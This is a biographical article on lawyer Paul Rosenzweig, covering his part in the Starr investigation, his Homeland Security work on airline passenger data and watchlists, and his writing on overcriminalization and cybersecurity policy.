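# Paul Rosenzweig: Legal Career, Government Service and Work on Cybersecurity

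## How was Paul Rosenzweig trained, and what did he do in the Starr investigation?

Paul Rosenzweig is an American lawyer who has worked as a federal prosecutor, as a senior counsel in Kenneth Starr's investigation of President Bill Clinton, and as a policy official at the US Department of Homeland Security. He later consulted, taught and wrote on cybersecurity and national security law. He joined Starr's office in November 1997, two months before the inquiry turned to Monica Lewinsky, and was the first to tell the office about her.

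### Training and early career

Rosenzweig studied science before law. He earned a bachelor's degree at Haverford College, in chemistry according to InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles people and groups in public policy. His faculty profile at American University Washington College of Law, *Paul Rosenzweig*, lists a master's degree in chemical oceanography from the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in San Diego and a law degree, cum laude, from the University of Chicago.

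InfluenceWatch dates Rosenzweig's law degree to 1983, but 1986 is more likely. Don Van Natta Jr. and Jill Abramson interviewed nearly two dozen people about a circle of Chicago classmates for a New York Times article in January 1999, and they placed Rosenzweig in the class of 1986 with two friends, Jerome Marcus and Richard Porter. Senator Tom Harkin (1999) put the article into the Congressional Record in *Clinton Impeachment*. InfluenceWatch may have used the year Rosenzweig started, since a three-year degree that ended in 1986 would have begun in 1983.

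After law school he clerked for Judge R. Lanier Anderson III of the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. GW Law's *Paul Rosenzweig*, a profile from the university where he lectures, credits him with positions in all three branches of the federal government since then. That implies some work for Congress, though the profile lists no post there. Van Natta and Abramson wrote that by June 1994 he had worked at the Justice Department and moved to a small Washington law firm.

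### The office he joined

An independent counsel was a prosecutor appointed by a panel of three judges to investigate senior executive officials, under a law that lapsed in 1999. The law was meant to solve the problem that the Justice Department answers to the president and so is badly placed to investigate him. Samuel Dash, who advised Starr on ethics, told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that every attorney general before Janet Reno had opposed the law. In 1993 Reno told senators that the department had "an inherent conflict" in such cases.

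An independent counsel who came upon a new matter still had to take it to the attorney general, who could ask the judges to give it to him or to someone else. Unlike ordinary prosecutors, he was also required by Section 595(c) of the law to send the House of Representatives any substantial and credible information that might be grounds for impeachment. Harkin thought the arrangement was flawed at best, because it let a prosecutor pursue one person without limits on money or time.

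Starr's inquiry expanded under these rules. In August 1994 he took over from Robert Fiske, whom the attorney general had appointed to investigate Whitewater, a failed Arkansas land deal in which the Clintons had been partners. The investigation led to guilty pleas and jury convictions of people connected to the president. The Independent reported that the McDougals, the Clintons' former partners in the deal, and Governor Jim Guy Tucker of Arkansas were found guilty of fraud and conspiracy in May 1996. The office also investigated the dismissal of White House travel staff, the White House's handling of FBI files, and the death of White House lawyer Vincent Foster. In *Statement of Kenneth Starr*, Starr said he was the first independent counsel to receive five distinct investigations.

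When Rosenzweig joined Starr's office in November 1997, the investigation had not yet produced a case against Clinton. In *Kenneth Starr's Testimony Before The House Judiciary Committee* (1998), Starr said that in December 1997 his office did not think the Whitewater evidence alone met the threshold for a report to Congress.

### The tip of January 1998

The new case came out of a lawsuit that Paula Jones, a former Arkansas state employee, had filed against Clinton in May 1994 for sexual harassment. Marcus and Porter, Rosenzweig's classmates, quietly helped her lawyers, and Marcus drafted legal documents for them. Rosenzweig expressed interest in working for Jones in June 1994, but lawyers in the case told the Times that he did no work for her. After he joined Starr, he and Marcus discussed the suit several times by telephone, according to a lawyer whom the reporters did not name.

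Meanwhile Linda Tripp, a Pentagon employee, had been taping her calls with Lewinsky, a former White House intern who was describing an affair with the president. Marcus told Rosenzweig about it on January 8, 1998. Van Natta and Abramson wrote that he telephoned, and the October 1998 Los Angeles Times report *Starr's Office Let Tripp Give Details to Jones' Lawyers* also describes a phone call. Joe Conason and Gene Lyons, in a book excerpt in the Washington Monthly, wrote that the two men spoke at a restaurant in Philadelphia, shortly before dining with Porter and George Conway, another lawyer who had helped Jones. Conason and Lyons were fierce critics of Starr, but they relied on Marcus's own account and a book by the Newsweek reporter Michael Isikoff, and neither man had a reason to invent the dinner. Marcus could also have both called Rosenzweig and met him that day.

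On January 9 Rosenzweig passed the information to Jackie Bennett, Starr's deputy in Washington. Starr's spokesman, Charles Bakaly, later said the office replied that it took information only through "the front door", meaning from the witness herself. According to Conason and Lyons, that answer reached Tripp through a chain of calls from Rosenzweig to Marcus to Porter to Tripp's friend Lucianne Goldberg. Tripp called Bennett on January 12 and wore a hidden microphone to lunch with Lewinsky the next day.

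On January 15 Starr's lawyers took the matter to the Justice Department, and on January 16 Reno applied to the judges. Their order, published by the Government Printing Office, extended Starr's jurisdiction instead of appointing another independent counsel. Clinton testified in the Jones case on January 17 and denied sexual relations with Lewinsky. The House impeached him that December for perjury and obstruction of justice, and the Senate acquitted him in February 1999.

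Passing on the tip is the best-documented part of Rosenzweig's work for Starr. The Times called him a prosecutor in the office, and later interviewers call him a senior counsel. Press coverage from the time contains a lot about whether the tip had compromised the investigation but little about his other duties.

The dispute was about what Reno knew when she agreed to the expansion. Eric Holder, her deputy, wrote in his notes of the January 15 meeting that Starr's team had had no contact with Jones's lawyers. A member of that team recorded Bennett giving the same assurance. Yet Rosenzweig had been talking to Marcus for two months. In February 1999, the Justice Department decided to open an inquiry into whether Starr's prosecutors had misled Reno, according to a second Times article that Harkin reprinted. Bakaly denied it, saying events had been moving fast. He had also said Rosenzweig told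 no colleague what he had learned about the Jones case. If so, Bennett may have given the assurance in good faith, but Reno would still have decided without a fact she might have wanted, since she could have sent the case to another prosecutor.

Porter's work for Jones created a second conflict, because he was a partner at Starr's law firm and the independent counsel law barred lawyers at that firm from representing people involved in the investigation. Conason and Lyons suspect that this is why Starr's report to Congress said the office received its information on January 12 and left out January 8. The later date fits the front-door rule, because Tripp did call that day, but it hides how she came to call. Starr testified that he did not recall Porter telling him about the Jones work. He also said it had not occurred to him that his own conversations with a Jones lawyer in 1994 were relevant.

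This bears on whether Starr was the right person to gather the evidence against Clinton, though it doesn't make that evidence false. Starr himself came to have doubts. FindLaw's *A Review of Benjamin Wittes's Starr* reports that he told Wittes, a journalist, that taking on the Lewinsky matter had been a "mistake".

### What he later made of the experience

After President Donald Trump nominated Brett Kavanaugh to the Supreme Court in 2018, Kavanaugh's dealings with the press while working for Starr became an issue, and reporters began calling Rosenzweig, his former colleague, about him. In R Street Institute's *‘Brett was involved’*, an extract from one of the resulting articles, Rosenzweig said he had always had the sense that Kavanaugh was gathering intelligence from reporters, not leaking to them. Kavanaugh's first big assignment had been to reinvestigate Foster's death, an apparent suicide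 that had prompted conspiracy theories, and Rosenzweig thought this required some contact with journalists. He added that many in the office had considered the new inquiry "overkill", but granted that putting such theories to rest means taking them seriously.

These are Rosenzweig's memories, and some are second-hand. By Conason and Lyons's account, the Foster inquiry was near its end when he arrived, so he cannot have watched Kavanaugh begin it. The R Street Institute's *Kavanaugh’s words on presidential probes come back to haunt him* includes a comment he had a better basis for making. He told Politico that if a case about Robert Mueller's work reached the court, Kavanaugh would be the only justice with direct personal experience of such an investigation.

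Rosenzweig also recorded a course on the subject, *Investigating American Presidents*, for The Great Courses. It has twelve lectures of about half an hour each and ends with a short interview. The course covers the scandals under Ulysses Grant and Warren Harding, Watergate, and the rise and fall of the independent counsel, as well as whether a sitting president can be indicted or can pardon himself. Several lectures cover events he knew firsthand. One uses the Whitewater and Lewinsky inquiries to explain when a president may withhold testimony, and another examines four tactics that helped Clinton win over the public. A third discusses how an investigator's report affects people it formally clears, who may carry the stigma permanently.

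Starr had faced that last question at the 1998 hearing, where Abbe Lowell, counsel for the committee's Democrats, compared his report with the one the Watergate prosecutor Leon Jaworski sent to Congress in 1974. Jaworski had passed on the facts without accusing anyone, while Starr's report referred to perjury and a "pattern of obstruction". Starr replied that Jaworski had worked without a statute, whereas Section 595(c) called for information that "may constitute" grounds for impeachment. He thought nobody could apply those words without making a judgment.

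### The Mueller letter

Rosenzweig made much the same point about Mueller, the special counsel who investigated Russian interference in the 2016 election and Trump's response to the inquiry. In a July 2019 interview, carried by Alabama Public Radio as *Former Federal Prosecutor Paul Rosenzweig Discusses Mueller's Testimony*, Rosenzweig said that Mueller was right to avoid the subject of impeachment. The independent counsel law had required Starr to report on it to Congress, but that law had lapsed, so Mueller worked under Justice Department regulations. These required him to report confidentially to the attorney general, and only about prosecution.

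Mueller did not say whether Trump should be prosecuted. He cited an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel that a sitting president cannot be indicted, and he thought it unfair to accuse someone who would get no trial. Attorney General William Barr and his deputy, Rod Rosenstein, then found the evidence "not sufficient" to establish that Trump had committed a crime, the Sun Journal reported.

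Rosenzweig signed Protect Democracy's *Statement by Former Federal Prosecutors* (2019), a public reply that appeared on May 6 with almost 400 names (The Washington Times, 2019) and had about 800 within days (ABA Journal, *About 800 ex-prosecutors say Trump would be charged with obstruction*). The signers, who had served under presidents of both parties, argued that Trump's conduct, as Mueller described it, would have led to "multiple felony charges" against anyone not protected by the policy against indicting a sitting president.

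The argument goes through the elements of the crime. Obstruction of justice requires an act that interferes, or tries to interfere, with the search for the truth, a corrupt intent, and a link to a pending proceeding. The letter finds all of these in three groups of acts:

- Trump told the White House counsel, Don McGahn, to have Mueller removed, and later pressed him to deny it and to write a false letter for the files.
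- He tried to limit the investigation. He pressed Attorney General Jeff Sessions, who had recused himself from it, to reverse that decision, and later asked a private citizen, Corey Lewandowski, to tell Sessions to confine Mueller to future elections.
- He tried to keep two witnesses, Michael Cohen and Paul Manafort, from cooperating, partly by hinting at pardons.

The signers then apply the department's test for bringing a case, which is whether a prosecutor could probably obtain and keep a conviction. They say this was not a close call.

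Barr fundamentally disagreed. According to PBS's *Former DOJ prosecutors cosign letter saying Trump would have been charged*, he said the no-indictment opinion had played no role in his conclusion. In his view, the evidence was insufficient no matter who the suspect was. The letter is strongest on intent, where it quotes Mueller's finding of "substantial evidence" that Trump meant to prevent scrutiny of his conduct. It is weaker on Trump's possible defenses, which it acknowledges but does not work through. The hundreds of signatures show that many experienced prosecutors would have brought the case, which is some evidence about Barr's judgment, but no court ever tested the charge.

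Rosenzweig went further than the letter. In April 2019 he had called Trump's attempts at obstruction "blunter by a thousandfold" than Clinton's and said that they justified impeachment proceedings. Power Line's *Former Ken Starr Aide Gets It Wildly Wrong* (2019), a post on a conservative blog, objected that Starr had found that Clinton lied under oath, in a deposition and before a grand jury, and that nobody had found the same of Trump. This is a fair objection to "thousandfold", which leaves out the worst of what Starr alleged. It applies less to Rosenzweig's narrower claim that July, in VICE News' *We Watched Mueller’s Testimony With One of Ken Starr’s Former Prosecutors*, that the obstruction case against Trump was stronger than the one Starr had built against Clinton. He also said that many former colleagues from Starr's office shared his view of Trump's conduct, though Starr did not.

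### Starr's return, and the Justice Department in 2025

In January 2020 Starr joined the team defending Trump in his first Senate impeachment trial. Rosenzweig could not see how this helped the president. He said in R Street Institute's *Ken Starr Returns to the Impeachment Fray, This Time for the Defense* that Starr had opposed claims of executive privilege throughout the Clinton case and wanted every witness to come forward, and that Trump would struggle to reconcile that history with his own conduct. Starr's 1998 testimony supports Rosenzweig's point about privilege, since Starr told the House that Clinton had abused his authority by invoking it.

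The independent counsel law addressed the danger that the Justice Department would go easy on a president. By 2025, Rosenzweig was worried instead about a president using the department against other people. The Society for the Rule of Law's *Paul Rosenzweig in The Atlantic* (2025) summarizes an essay from that spring, in which he accused the Trump administration of turning the justice system on its opponents, using it to reward allies, and driving dissenters out of the department. He argued that equal treatment depends on staff who apply the law neutrally and give nobody reason to fear retribution or expect favors, and he feared that it might be too late to restore the faith Americans once had in the law.

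He returned to the subject in an essay on September 22, two days after Trump publicly demanded that Attorney General Pam Bondi act against Letitia James, the attorney general of New York, James Comey, the former FBI director, and Senator Adam Schiff. AlterNet's *'Utterly transgressive'* quotes the essay at length. Rosenzweig wrote that Trump had ordered investigations of his critics before but now appeared to be ordering indictments. He called the difference "categorical" and said it broke a norm of Justice Department independence that dated from Watergate. He also thought it unlikely that any of the three had committed a federal crime.

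## What did he do at the Department of Homeland Security, and what work has he done since?

Rosenzweig opened a law office in 2000, after more than a decade spent mostly as a prosecutor, and for two years he mainly defended people accused of white-collar crimes. By June 2002 he was a senior legal research fellow at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, and was also teaching criminal law at George Mason University. His work for Congress was as investigative counsel to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, a detail missing from his GW Law biography but included in Nextgov's 2005 profile, *Conservative at helm of privacy panel*.

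### The case against overcriminalization

At Heritage he argued against overcriminalization, the tendency of legislatures to make too much conduct a crime, often without requiring a guilty state of mind. Rosenzweig (2002) explained the idea to a Senate subcommittee that was examining whether white-collar criminals were punished too lightly. He still agreed with the treasury secretary that the culprits at Enron, the energy company that had recently collapsed, should hang "from the very highest branch" if the allegations against the company were true.

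Rosenzweig said Congress had made crimes of regulatory breaches that are not wrong in themselves and had let prosecutors charge managers for what amounted to other people's acts. He said it had also weakened or dropped the requirement of a guilty mind, so someone could break federal law by accidentally killing a migratory bird. An American Bar Association task force had counted more than 3,500 federal offenses in 1999, drawing on over 10,000 regulations. Rosenzweig had heard that the Congressional Research Service considered a complete list virtually impossible.

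His practical argument was that the chance of getting caught deters would-be fraudsters more than the likely sentence does, and that investigators who pursue technical violations have less time to find fraud. He therefore wanted prosecutors to leave carelessness to tort law, under which injured people can sue for damages but nobody goes to prison.

He also challenged the idea that judges were soft on white-collar defendants. In fiscal year 2000, federal courts imprisoned 94.2% of convicted drug traffickers but only 53.5% of people convicted of fraud. Much of that gap came from mandatory sentences. Among the roughly 11,000 offenders for whom judges had a choice, they imprisoned 35.6% of those convicted of fraud, compared with 31.2% for drug possession and 48.5% for trafficking. These figures support his claim that Congress, more than the courts, had created the disparity. They don't show whether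 fraud sentences were long enough, a question he admitted he could not answer. At the same hearing, James Comey, then a federal prosecutor, responded for the Justice Department by calling for tougher penalties (Comey, 2002).

Three months later Rosenzweig applied his argument to a counterterrorism bill that a Senate committee had approved. The bill would let the Environmental Protection Agency order chemical companies to make their plants safer against attack, and would make it a crime to disobey. In *The Chemical Security Act* (2002), he objected that this treated the victim of a crime as the criminal. By the same logic, he wrote, the law could punish a homeowner for having no burglar alarm, or a car owner for not fitting a steering-wheel lock if the car is stolen and hits a pedestrian. He also warned that under the bill a list of plants' weaknesses would be published, where terrorists could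 read it. He thought the market and tort suits would improve safety better than federal orders.

The burglary comparison is weak because a burglar mostly harms the homeowner, whereas an attack on a chemical plant could kill its neighbors. The stolen car is a closer comparison, but a company under this bill would have committed its offense by defying a regulator's order, not by suffering an attack. Rosenzweig also did not address how his alternative would work if a company sued by its neighbors argued in court, as he had insisted, that the terrorist's crime really causes the harm. In the next Congress, the same committee approved a bill that required security plans, according to the Congressional Research Service (2005), while a rival bill still called for safer technology.

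Rosenzweig broadened the argument in April 2003 in a paper on the criminalization of social and economic conduct. Its *Executive Summary* (2003) traces criminal law to two old requirements, a bad act and a guilty mind. He wrote that legislators gain public approval by adding crimes and rarely count the costs, and that judges do little to stop them. Prosecutors, many of them unelected, can then choose from a huge number of offenses when deciding whom to charge, he argued. *Overcriminalization* (2005), his epilogue to a set of law review articles, proposes first measuring how many crimes there are, what they cost and what they achieve, and then reforming the criminal code.

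### From privacy adviser to official

In April 2005 Rosenzweig became the first chairman of a committee that advised the Department of Homeland Security on privacy. Nextgov's *Rosenzweig to chair DHS privacy group* (2005) reported that the committee's 20 members, from industry, government and universities, elected him unanimously. He said he wanted to get away from the assumption that more security must mean less liberty, and to look for ways of increasing both.

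His selection was controversial because he had supported Total Information Awareness, a Defense Department plan to search credit card purchases and other records for signs of terrorism. He thought it could work with safeguards, but the department dropped it after criticism from Congress and privacy groups. eWeek found him a strange choice to lead a privacy panel, but Jim Dempsey, who ran the privacy organization Center for Democracy and Technology, credited him with moving the debate away from trade-offs.

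He chaired the committee only briefly. By the autumn he had joined the department itself, working in the policy office under Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency whom the Senate confirmed in October 2005. The office developed policy and planned strategy for the department, which had brought together 22 agencies.

Rosenzweig served at the department from 2005 to 2009, beginning as counselor to Baker. He was also acting assistant secretary for international affairs. In July 2007, Michael Chertoff, the secretary of homeland security, made him deputy assistant secretary for policy, according to Nextgov's *Chertoff names deputy assistant secretary for policy* (2007). The job made him second in command of the office. GW Law calls him the first person in that job but dates it to 2005–09, his whole time at the department. He either still held the international post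 or had returned to it by February 2008, when he testified under both titles.

### The dispute over airline passenger data

His best-documented work there was a long argument with the European Union about passenger name records, the information an airline holds about a booking. A record can include the traveler's phone number, form of payment, seat and past trips. US law had required airlines to share these records since late 2001, but European privacy law restricted what they could send abroad. A 2004 agreement protected airlines that complied with the US law. In May 2006 the European Court of Justice annulled it, and the EU gave notice that the agreement would end on September 30.

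That September, Rosenzweig and Jayson Ahern of Customs and Border Protection, the DHS agency that checks arriving travelers, defended the American position in the Senate. They said passport details let officers look up people already on a watchlist, but booking records can connect an unknown person to a known terrorist, for example through a shared phone number. They reported 4,801 positive matches to known or suspected terrorists. But that figure combined both kinds of data and included people the government already suspected, so it is poor evidence that booking records have special value.

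They also played down the court's ruling as a "technicality" and said they expected airlines to keep sending data. They were right that the court had not found that American access breached privacy law. The agreement failed because the Europeans had concluded it on the wrong legal basis (Federal Register, 2007). But the ruling left the privacy question open, and airlines faced legal risk in Europe once the agreement lapsed.

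The department let it lapse. Baker's memoir later described this as calling Europe's bluff, with support from Chertoff and Rosenzweig. Papers, Please!'s *Former DHS policy director describes “calling the EU bluff” on PNR* (2010), a post by campaigners for freedom of movement, accused the department of taking data in violation of European law and Baker of ignoring human rights. But the post conceded that Baker had judged the Europeans correctly, because they had punished no airline. The gap lasted almost three weeks, until the two sides reached an interim agreement on October 19.

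The two sides also disagreed about how the department should get the data. The Europeans wanted airlines to send records at set times, instead of letting American officers access the airlines' reservation systems directly. The Department of Homeland Security (2008) insisted that any such system also give officers records on demand, before or between the scheduled transmissions. By its account, the European negotiators had acknowledged in 2006 that airlines must meet the American requirements.

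Chertoff and two European officials initialed a longer-term agreement on June 28, 2007, according to Government Technology's *DHS and EU Reach Agreement for Collection of Transatlantic Passenger Flight Data* (2007). Business Travel News' *Privacy Concerns Surround PNR Deal* reported that the agreement cut the number of data fields from 34 to 19 but extended storage from three and a half years to 15. Susan Gurley, who led an association of corporate travel executives, called it a European victory and took the cut as proof that much of the earlier collection had been unnecessary. Business Travel News' *U.S. Seeks to Tighten Int'l Air Security While Promoting Inbound Travel* reported that Peter Hustinx, the EU's data protection supervisor, had "grave concerns" about the longer storage, American agencies' access to the data, and the lack of a way for Europeans to check their own records.

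European law allowed personal data to go only to countries whose privacy protections the EU judged adequate. In November 2007 Rosenzweig said that the EU should stop applying this test to law enforcement and public safety. Statewatch's *EU-USA* and EDRi's *High Level Contact Group talks about EU-US personal data issues* (2008) both reported the remark in their coverage of secretive talks on a general data-sharing agreement. EDRi's *The EDPS' opinion on the US-EU data exchange agreement* (2008) reports that Hustinx, responding to those talks a year later, accepted more sharing in criminal cases only if people could take the authorities to court. This was a serious objection to Rosenzweig's position, since someone whom a government wrongly flags needs a remedy whatever the purpose of the data.

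In *An EU PNR System* (2016), Rosenzweig wrote that he had spent more than two years on this argument. The European Parliament had just voted 461 to 179 for a passenger data system of its own, after attacks in Paris and Brussels, and he found the irony "rather deep". The vote supports his view that the records are useful, but the Europeans had not abandoned their side of the argument. Their plan would mask names and contact details after six months and keep the data for five years, a third of the period the Americans had obtained in 2007.

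### Watchlists and visa-free travel

Rosenzweig also defended the government's terrorist watchlist. Airlines then compared passengers' names with the No Fly list, and people with similar names suffered repeated delays. In October 2007 he told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that the department should take over the checks through a program called Secure Flight. The department would have more current lists and could clear up mistaken matches before a passenger reached the airport.

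A new complaints office had received about 21,900 requests in eight months and resolved just over half of them. Rosenzweig attributed most of the unresolved requests to travelers who had not yet sent supporting documents. He added that mistaken matches were a tiny fraction of all checks. That was true, but the department was checking hundreds of millions of travelers a year, so a tiny fraction could still mean many mistaken matches.

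Privacy groups objected more broadly to the Automated Targeting System, software that used passenger data to assess risk. Government Executive's *DHS traveler screening system under fire from privacy advocates* (2007) reported that they considered it secret profiling. Rosenzweig replied that the department had no interest in a traveler's union membership, sexual orientation or reading. Officers could see such details in an airline's record only when a case required it and a senior official agreed. He pointed out that the department had published these rules. His reply addressed the misuse of sensitive facts better than it addressed secrecy, because travelers still could not see how the software had assessed them.

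His other subject was the Visa Waiver Program, which in 2006 let citizens of 27 countries visit for up to 90 days without a visa. He and Ahern told the Senate that year that the program evaluated whole countries but should also evaluate individual travelers. A 2007 law moved in that direction by requiring an online check of each traveler before departure. It also let countries with higher visa refusal rates join if the department met certain conditions, including having a system that could verify the departure of 97% of foreigners leaving through US airports.

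In his February 2008 testimony, *Impact of the "Implementing Recommendations of the 9/11 Commission Act of 2007"*, Rosenzweig argued that expanding visa-free travel would itself improve security, because countries wanted it badly enough to share information on criminals and report stolen passports in return. The Czech Republic had signed up that week, and seven other countries hoped to follow.

In *Weaknesses in the Visa Waiver Program* (2008), Jessica Vaughan objected that the program was expanding before the tools needed to manage it were ready. She worked for the Center for Immigration Studies, which favors less immigration, but the timing partly supports her, since the online check was still months away. However, the law barred the department from admitting the new countries under relaxed rules until the check was in place, so the department risked little by negotiating early.

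The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, objected more strongly. GAO (2008) found that the government could not identify visitors who overstayed, and that the department's plan for meeting the 97% requirement would not fix this. A high match rate among people who leave reveals little about those who stay. Rosenzweig acknowledged that the department had not yet decided how to calculate the rate.

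### Consulting, teaching and fellowships since 2009

Rosenzweig left the department in 2009 and returned to the Heritage Foundation as a visiting fellow, a post the foundation dates to 2009–2017. He also founded Red Branch Consulting, a small firm that advises on homeland security and cybersecurity. His biographies don't include its founding date, but he was running it by about 2013, when the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank, listed him as the firm's founder. He still runs it, according to his current Lawfare biography.

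By about 2013 he was also a senior advisor to the Chertoff Group, his former boss's security consultancy. He still held that role after joining the R Street Institute, according to a biography from George Mason University's National Security Institute. A later biography from the National Task Force on Election Crises omits the role, so he may have given it up.

He has been a professorial lecturer in law at George Washington University since at least 2013. Cato Unbound, an online journal, also lists him as an adjunct professor at the National Defense University, which trains military officers and officials. In 2011 he held a Carnegie fellowship in national security journalism at Northwestern University's Medill School. He was still lecturing at Northwestern in December 2017, when the R Street Institute (2017) announced that he was joining its staff.

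He had started at R Street, a free-market think tank, on November 20. In *A Brief Personal Note* (2017), Rosenzweig wrote that its pragmatism suited his preference for policy based on facts. He quoted its view that governments must sometimes deal with externalities, the costs that one person's decisions impose on others. R Street now lists him as a former resident senior fellow but doesn't give the date he left. It was still publicizing his press comments in January 2020, so he probably left after that. He is now a senior fellow in the Tech, Law & Security Program at American University.

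The Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian legal network, lists Rosenzweig as a member of a hearing committee in the District of Columbia's disciplinary system for lawyers and of a federal appeals court's committee on admissions and grievances. He has also served on the American Bar Association's cybersecurity task force and its standing committee on national security law.

Several of these biographies call him a contributing editor of Lawfare, a website on national security law. Lawfare's current biography of him omits this title, though it lists his posts at both universities and his seat on the board of the *Journal of National Security Law and Policy*. Lawfare is the better source on its own staff, so he has probably stopped being a contributing editor, though Lawfare gives no date.

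## What has he written about national security and cyberspace?

In 2005, the year he moved from the Heritage Foundation to DHS, Rosenzweig published *Winning the Long War*, a book about terrorism, with James Jay Carafano, a defense analyst at Heritage. After leaving government, he wrote mostly about computer networks. As in the airline dispute, he had to consider what the government should do about a danger when private companies hold most of the information.

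### Lessons from the Cold War

The book's premise is that the United States defeated the Soviet Union while keeping its economy strong and its basic freedoms intact, according to *Winning the Long War*, the Manhattan Institute's notice for an event about the book. Rosenzweig, Carafano and Robblee (2005) set out the argument chapter by chapter in *Winning the Long War*, a study guide for classes. They wanted Americans to prepare for a long struggle instead of reacting to each attack.

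Some of the lessons are about what to change. The Cold War had left the United States with separate intelligence agencies that were good at technical collection and tactical detail but weak on strategy. The armed forces also needed special units to govern a country after the fighting stopped, a pressing matter two years after the invasion of Iraq.

Other lessons are about what to repeat. The authors thought a country that pursued only security or only prosperity would lose a long war, so they wanted to protect defense spending, cut wasteful spending elsewhere and keep trade free. They also wanted to discredit the enemy's ideology, as in the Cold War, and to support Muslims who argued for moderation and secular government.

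On civil liberties, they wrote that the balance between liberty and order shifts toward order in dangerous times and corrects itself later. They supported the Patriot Act, which expanded the government's surveillance powers after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and credited it with letting intelligence agents and police work together. Before the act, investigators could use intelligence-gathering powers only when foreign intelligence was the "primary purpose". They also called for a regular system of preventive detention, or holding people to stop a future attack. In return, Congress and the courts would review how the executive used its powers, and Congress would update the privacy laws.

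The weakest part of this argument is the idea that the balance corrects itself. A correction that comes years later does little for someone detained in the meantime, and the authors admitted that nobody yet knew the full extent of the terrorist threat. Their guide does ask students whether preventive detention is constitutional and what limits it needs. The argument also relies on officials accepting oversight, and Rosenzweig's 2025 essays on the Justice Department describe an administration he thought was breaking such restraints.

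A post on a personal blog, *Winning the LONG WAR, a book review* (2012), called the book "an excellent guide". The reviewer most valued its discussion of a 1946 document by George Kennan, the diplomat whose ideas shaped the American policy of containing the Soviet Union.

### What counts as conflict in cyberspace

*Cyber Warfare* came out in January 2013. Rosenzweig (2013) admitted when he announced it on Lawfare that the book was about much more than war, and that his publisher thought "Cyber Warfare" would sell better than "Cyber Conflicts". The book also covers espionage, terrorism and crime, and has a chapter on what he called cyber-insurgency, the campaigns of groups such as the hacker collective Anonymous. He did not expect anyone to win this conflict, and thought the most a country could do was limit the damage while keeping the benefits of being connected.

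In *Cybersecurity and Public Goods*, a 2011 essay for the Hoover Institution that he adapted for the book, Rosenzweig gave a technical reason for treating all these things together. An intruder needs a weakness in a system, a way to reach it, and a payload, the code that carries out the intruder's aim. Spies, thieves and saboteurs can all find and reach a weakness in the same way, and a payload may lie dormant for years, so a defender often can't tell what kind of intrusion it is until the effects appear. Rosenzweig compared this to seeing a plane cross the border without knowing whether it is an airliner, a spy plane or a bomber.

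Tracing an intruder is also slow and expensive. This matters legally because police handle theft, while a sufficiently destructive attack might justify military force. In the book, he concluded that the existing law of war is poorly suited to cyberspace and that nobody knows which rules would apply.

Rosenzweig thought open cyber war between states was unlikely, though its consequences could be grave. Stuxnet, malicious software that disrupted Iran's nuclear program, had shown that code could do physical damage. His position was closer to the skeptics' than the title of his 2013 book, *Cyber Warfare*, suggests. In *Cyber War Will Not Take Place*, published the same year, Thomas Rid accepted that war would extend into cyberspace but thought its role there would be more limited than doomsayers claimed. Schneier on Security's *Book Review* (2013) found Rid convincing and complained that people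 were using frightening talk of cyber war to justify major changes to the internet. Rosenzweig's title adds to that talk, even though the book itself is measured.

Rosenzweig was also skeptical of the reported costs of cybercrime. The security company McAfee had put worldwide losses at $1 trillion a year, a figure his publisher used to advertise the book. Rosenzweig pointed out that most of the losses in such estimates were guesses about stolen intellectual property. A British study had estimated total losses of £27 billion, but only £3.7 billion of that came from fraud and identity theft. Applying a similar proportion to McAfee's figure, he arrived at about $100 billion, though the British ratio gives closer to $140 billion.

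Another of his arguments about cost is less careful. A survey of 45 large American companies found that they spent a median of $3.8 million a year on cybersecurity. He took this as a sign that the threat was fairly modest, since a rational company would not spend more on prevention than it expected to lose. But he argued in the same essay that companies don't bear the full cost of security failures, in which case their spending understates the harm to everyone else.

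### What he wanted from government and from companies

Rosenzweig divided cybersecurity work between government and business by asking which parts of it are public goods. A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can easily be kept from using. Markets tend to supply too little of such goods because people wait for someone else to pay. He considered firewalls and antivirus software private goods that companies could buy for themselves. Information about threats, however, is a public good, since a warning is just as useful to the second company that receives it.

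Google made the surprising decision to ask the National Security Agency for help after an intrusion from China, which the company disclosed in January 2010. Rosenzweig reasoned that Google had as much technical skill as anyone, but the agency might know things about the attackers that Google did not.

He therefore wanted the government above all to promote the sharing of threat information. Companies complained that privacy law stopped them from sharing it, but he thought they exaggerated. A 1986 law on electronic communications lets service providers disclose data to protect their own "rights or property" or when customers consent. He conceded that these exceptions might not cover routine sharing, but he blamed cautious lawyers more than the law. Within the government, he blamed secrecy and slow internal reviews. In a GAO survey he cited, only 27% of companies said they were getting timely,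 usable warnings to a great or moderate extent.

Rosenzweig's solution was a Cybersecurity Assurance Corporation, a nonprofit chartered by Congress, like the American Red Cross. Agencies and companies would pool classified and commercially sensitive information there. Private control would guard against government abuse, and auditors could continuously check how the corporation handled personal data. Rosenzweig raised the main objection himself, that it would become a "cyber Fort Knox", a single target whose loss would be catastrophic. He also recognized that companies might use it to serve their own interests, but he did not explain how to reduce either risk.

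He doubted that regulators could do much better, because he thought the technology would probably be obsolete by the time an agency finished writing a rule. But he did not think industry could govern itself either. Maine lobstermen can police their own catch because there are few of them and a bad reputation hurts them, and neither is true of the internet. He thought making companies liable for careless security was more promising in theory, and he later developed that idea at length.

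In the book, he also wanted the government to stop intrusions before they happened. He compared American defenses to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that the German army bypassed in 1940. Stopping intrusions early means inspecting private traffic, which raises problems under the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches. In the 2011 essay, he thought courts might allow such a program if it carried no criminal penalties, but feared that the policy questions might prove "intractable".

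He had also warned there that malware can hide anywhere in a message, so exempting the text of emails from inspection would show attackers where to put it. Yet in the book he suggested that officials could monitor data about communications but should need a court order to read the contents. That rule protects privacy, but it leaves attackers able to hide malware in the text.

Some of the endorsements he quoted came from people he had worked with, including Chertoff, his former boss, and Mike Rogers, chairman of the House Intelligence Committee. Rogers said Rosenzweig had been "a tremendous resource" when the committee wrote its cybersecurity legislation. The committee's bill on information sharing failed in the Senate, partly over privacy, which the book mentions only in passing.

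### Lectures and edited books

Rosenzweig recorded two lecture series for The Great Courses before his series on presidential investigations. *Thinking About Cybersecurity* (2013) covers many of the same topics as *Cyber Warfare*, from crime to war. *The Surveillance State* (2016) is about large-scale data collection and its effect on freedom.

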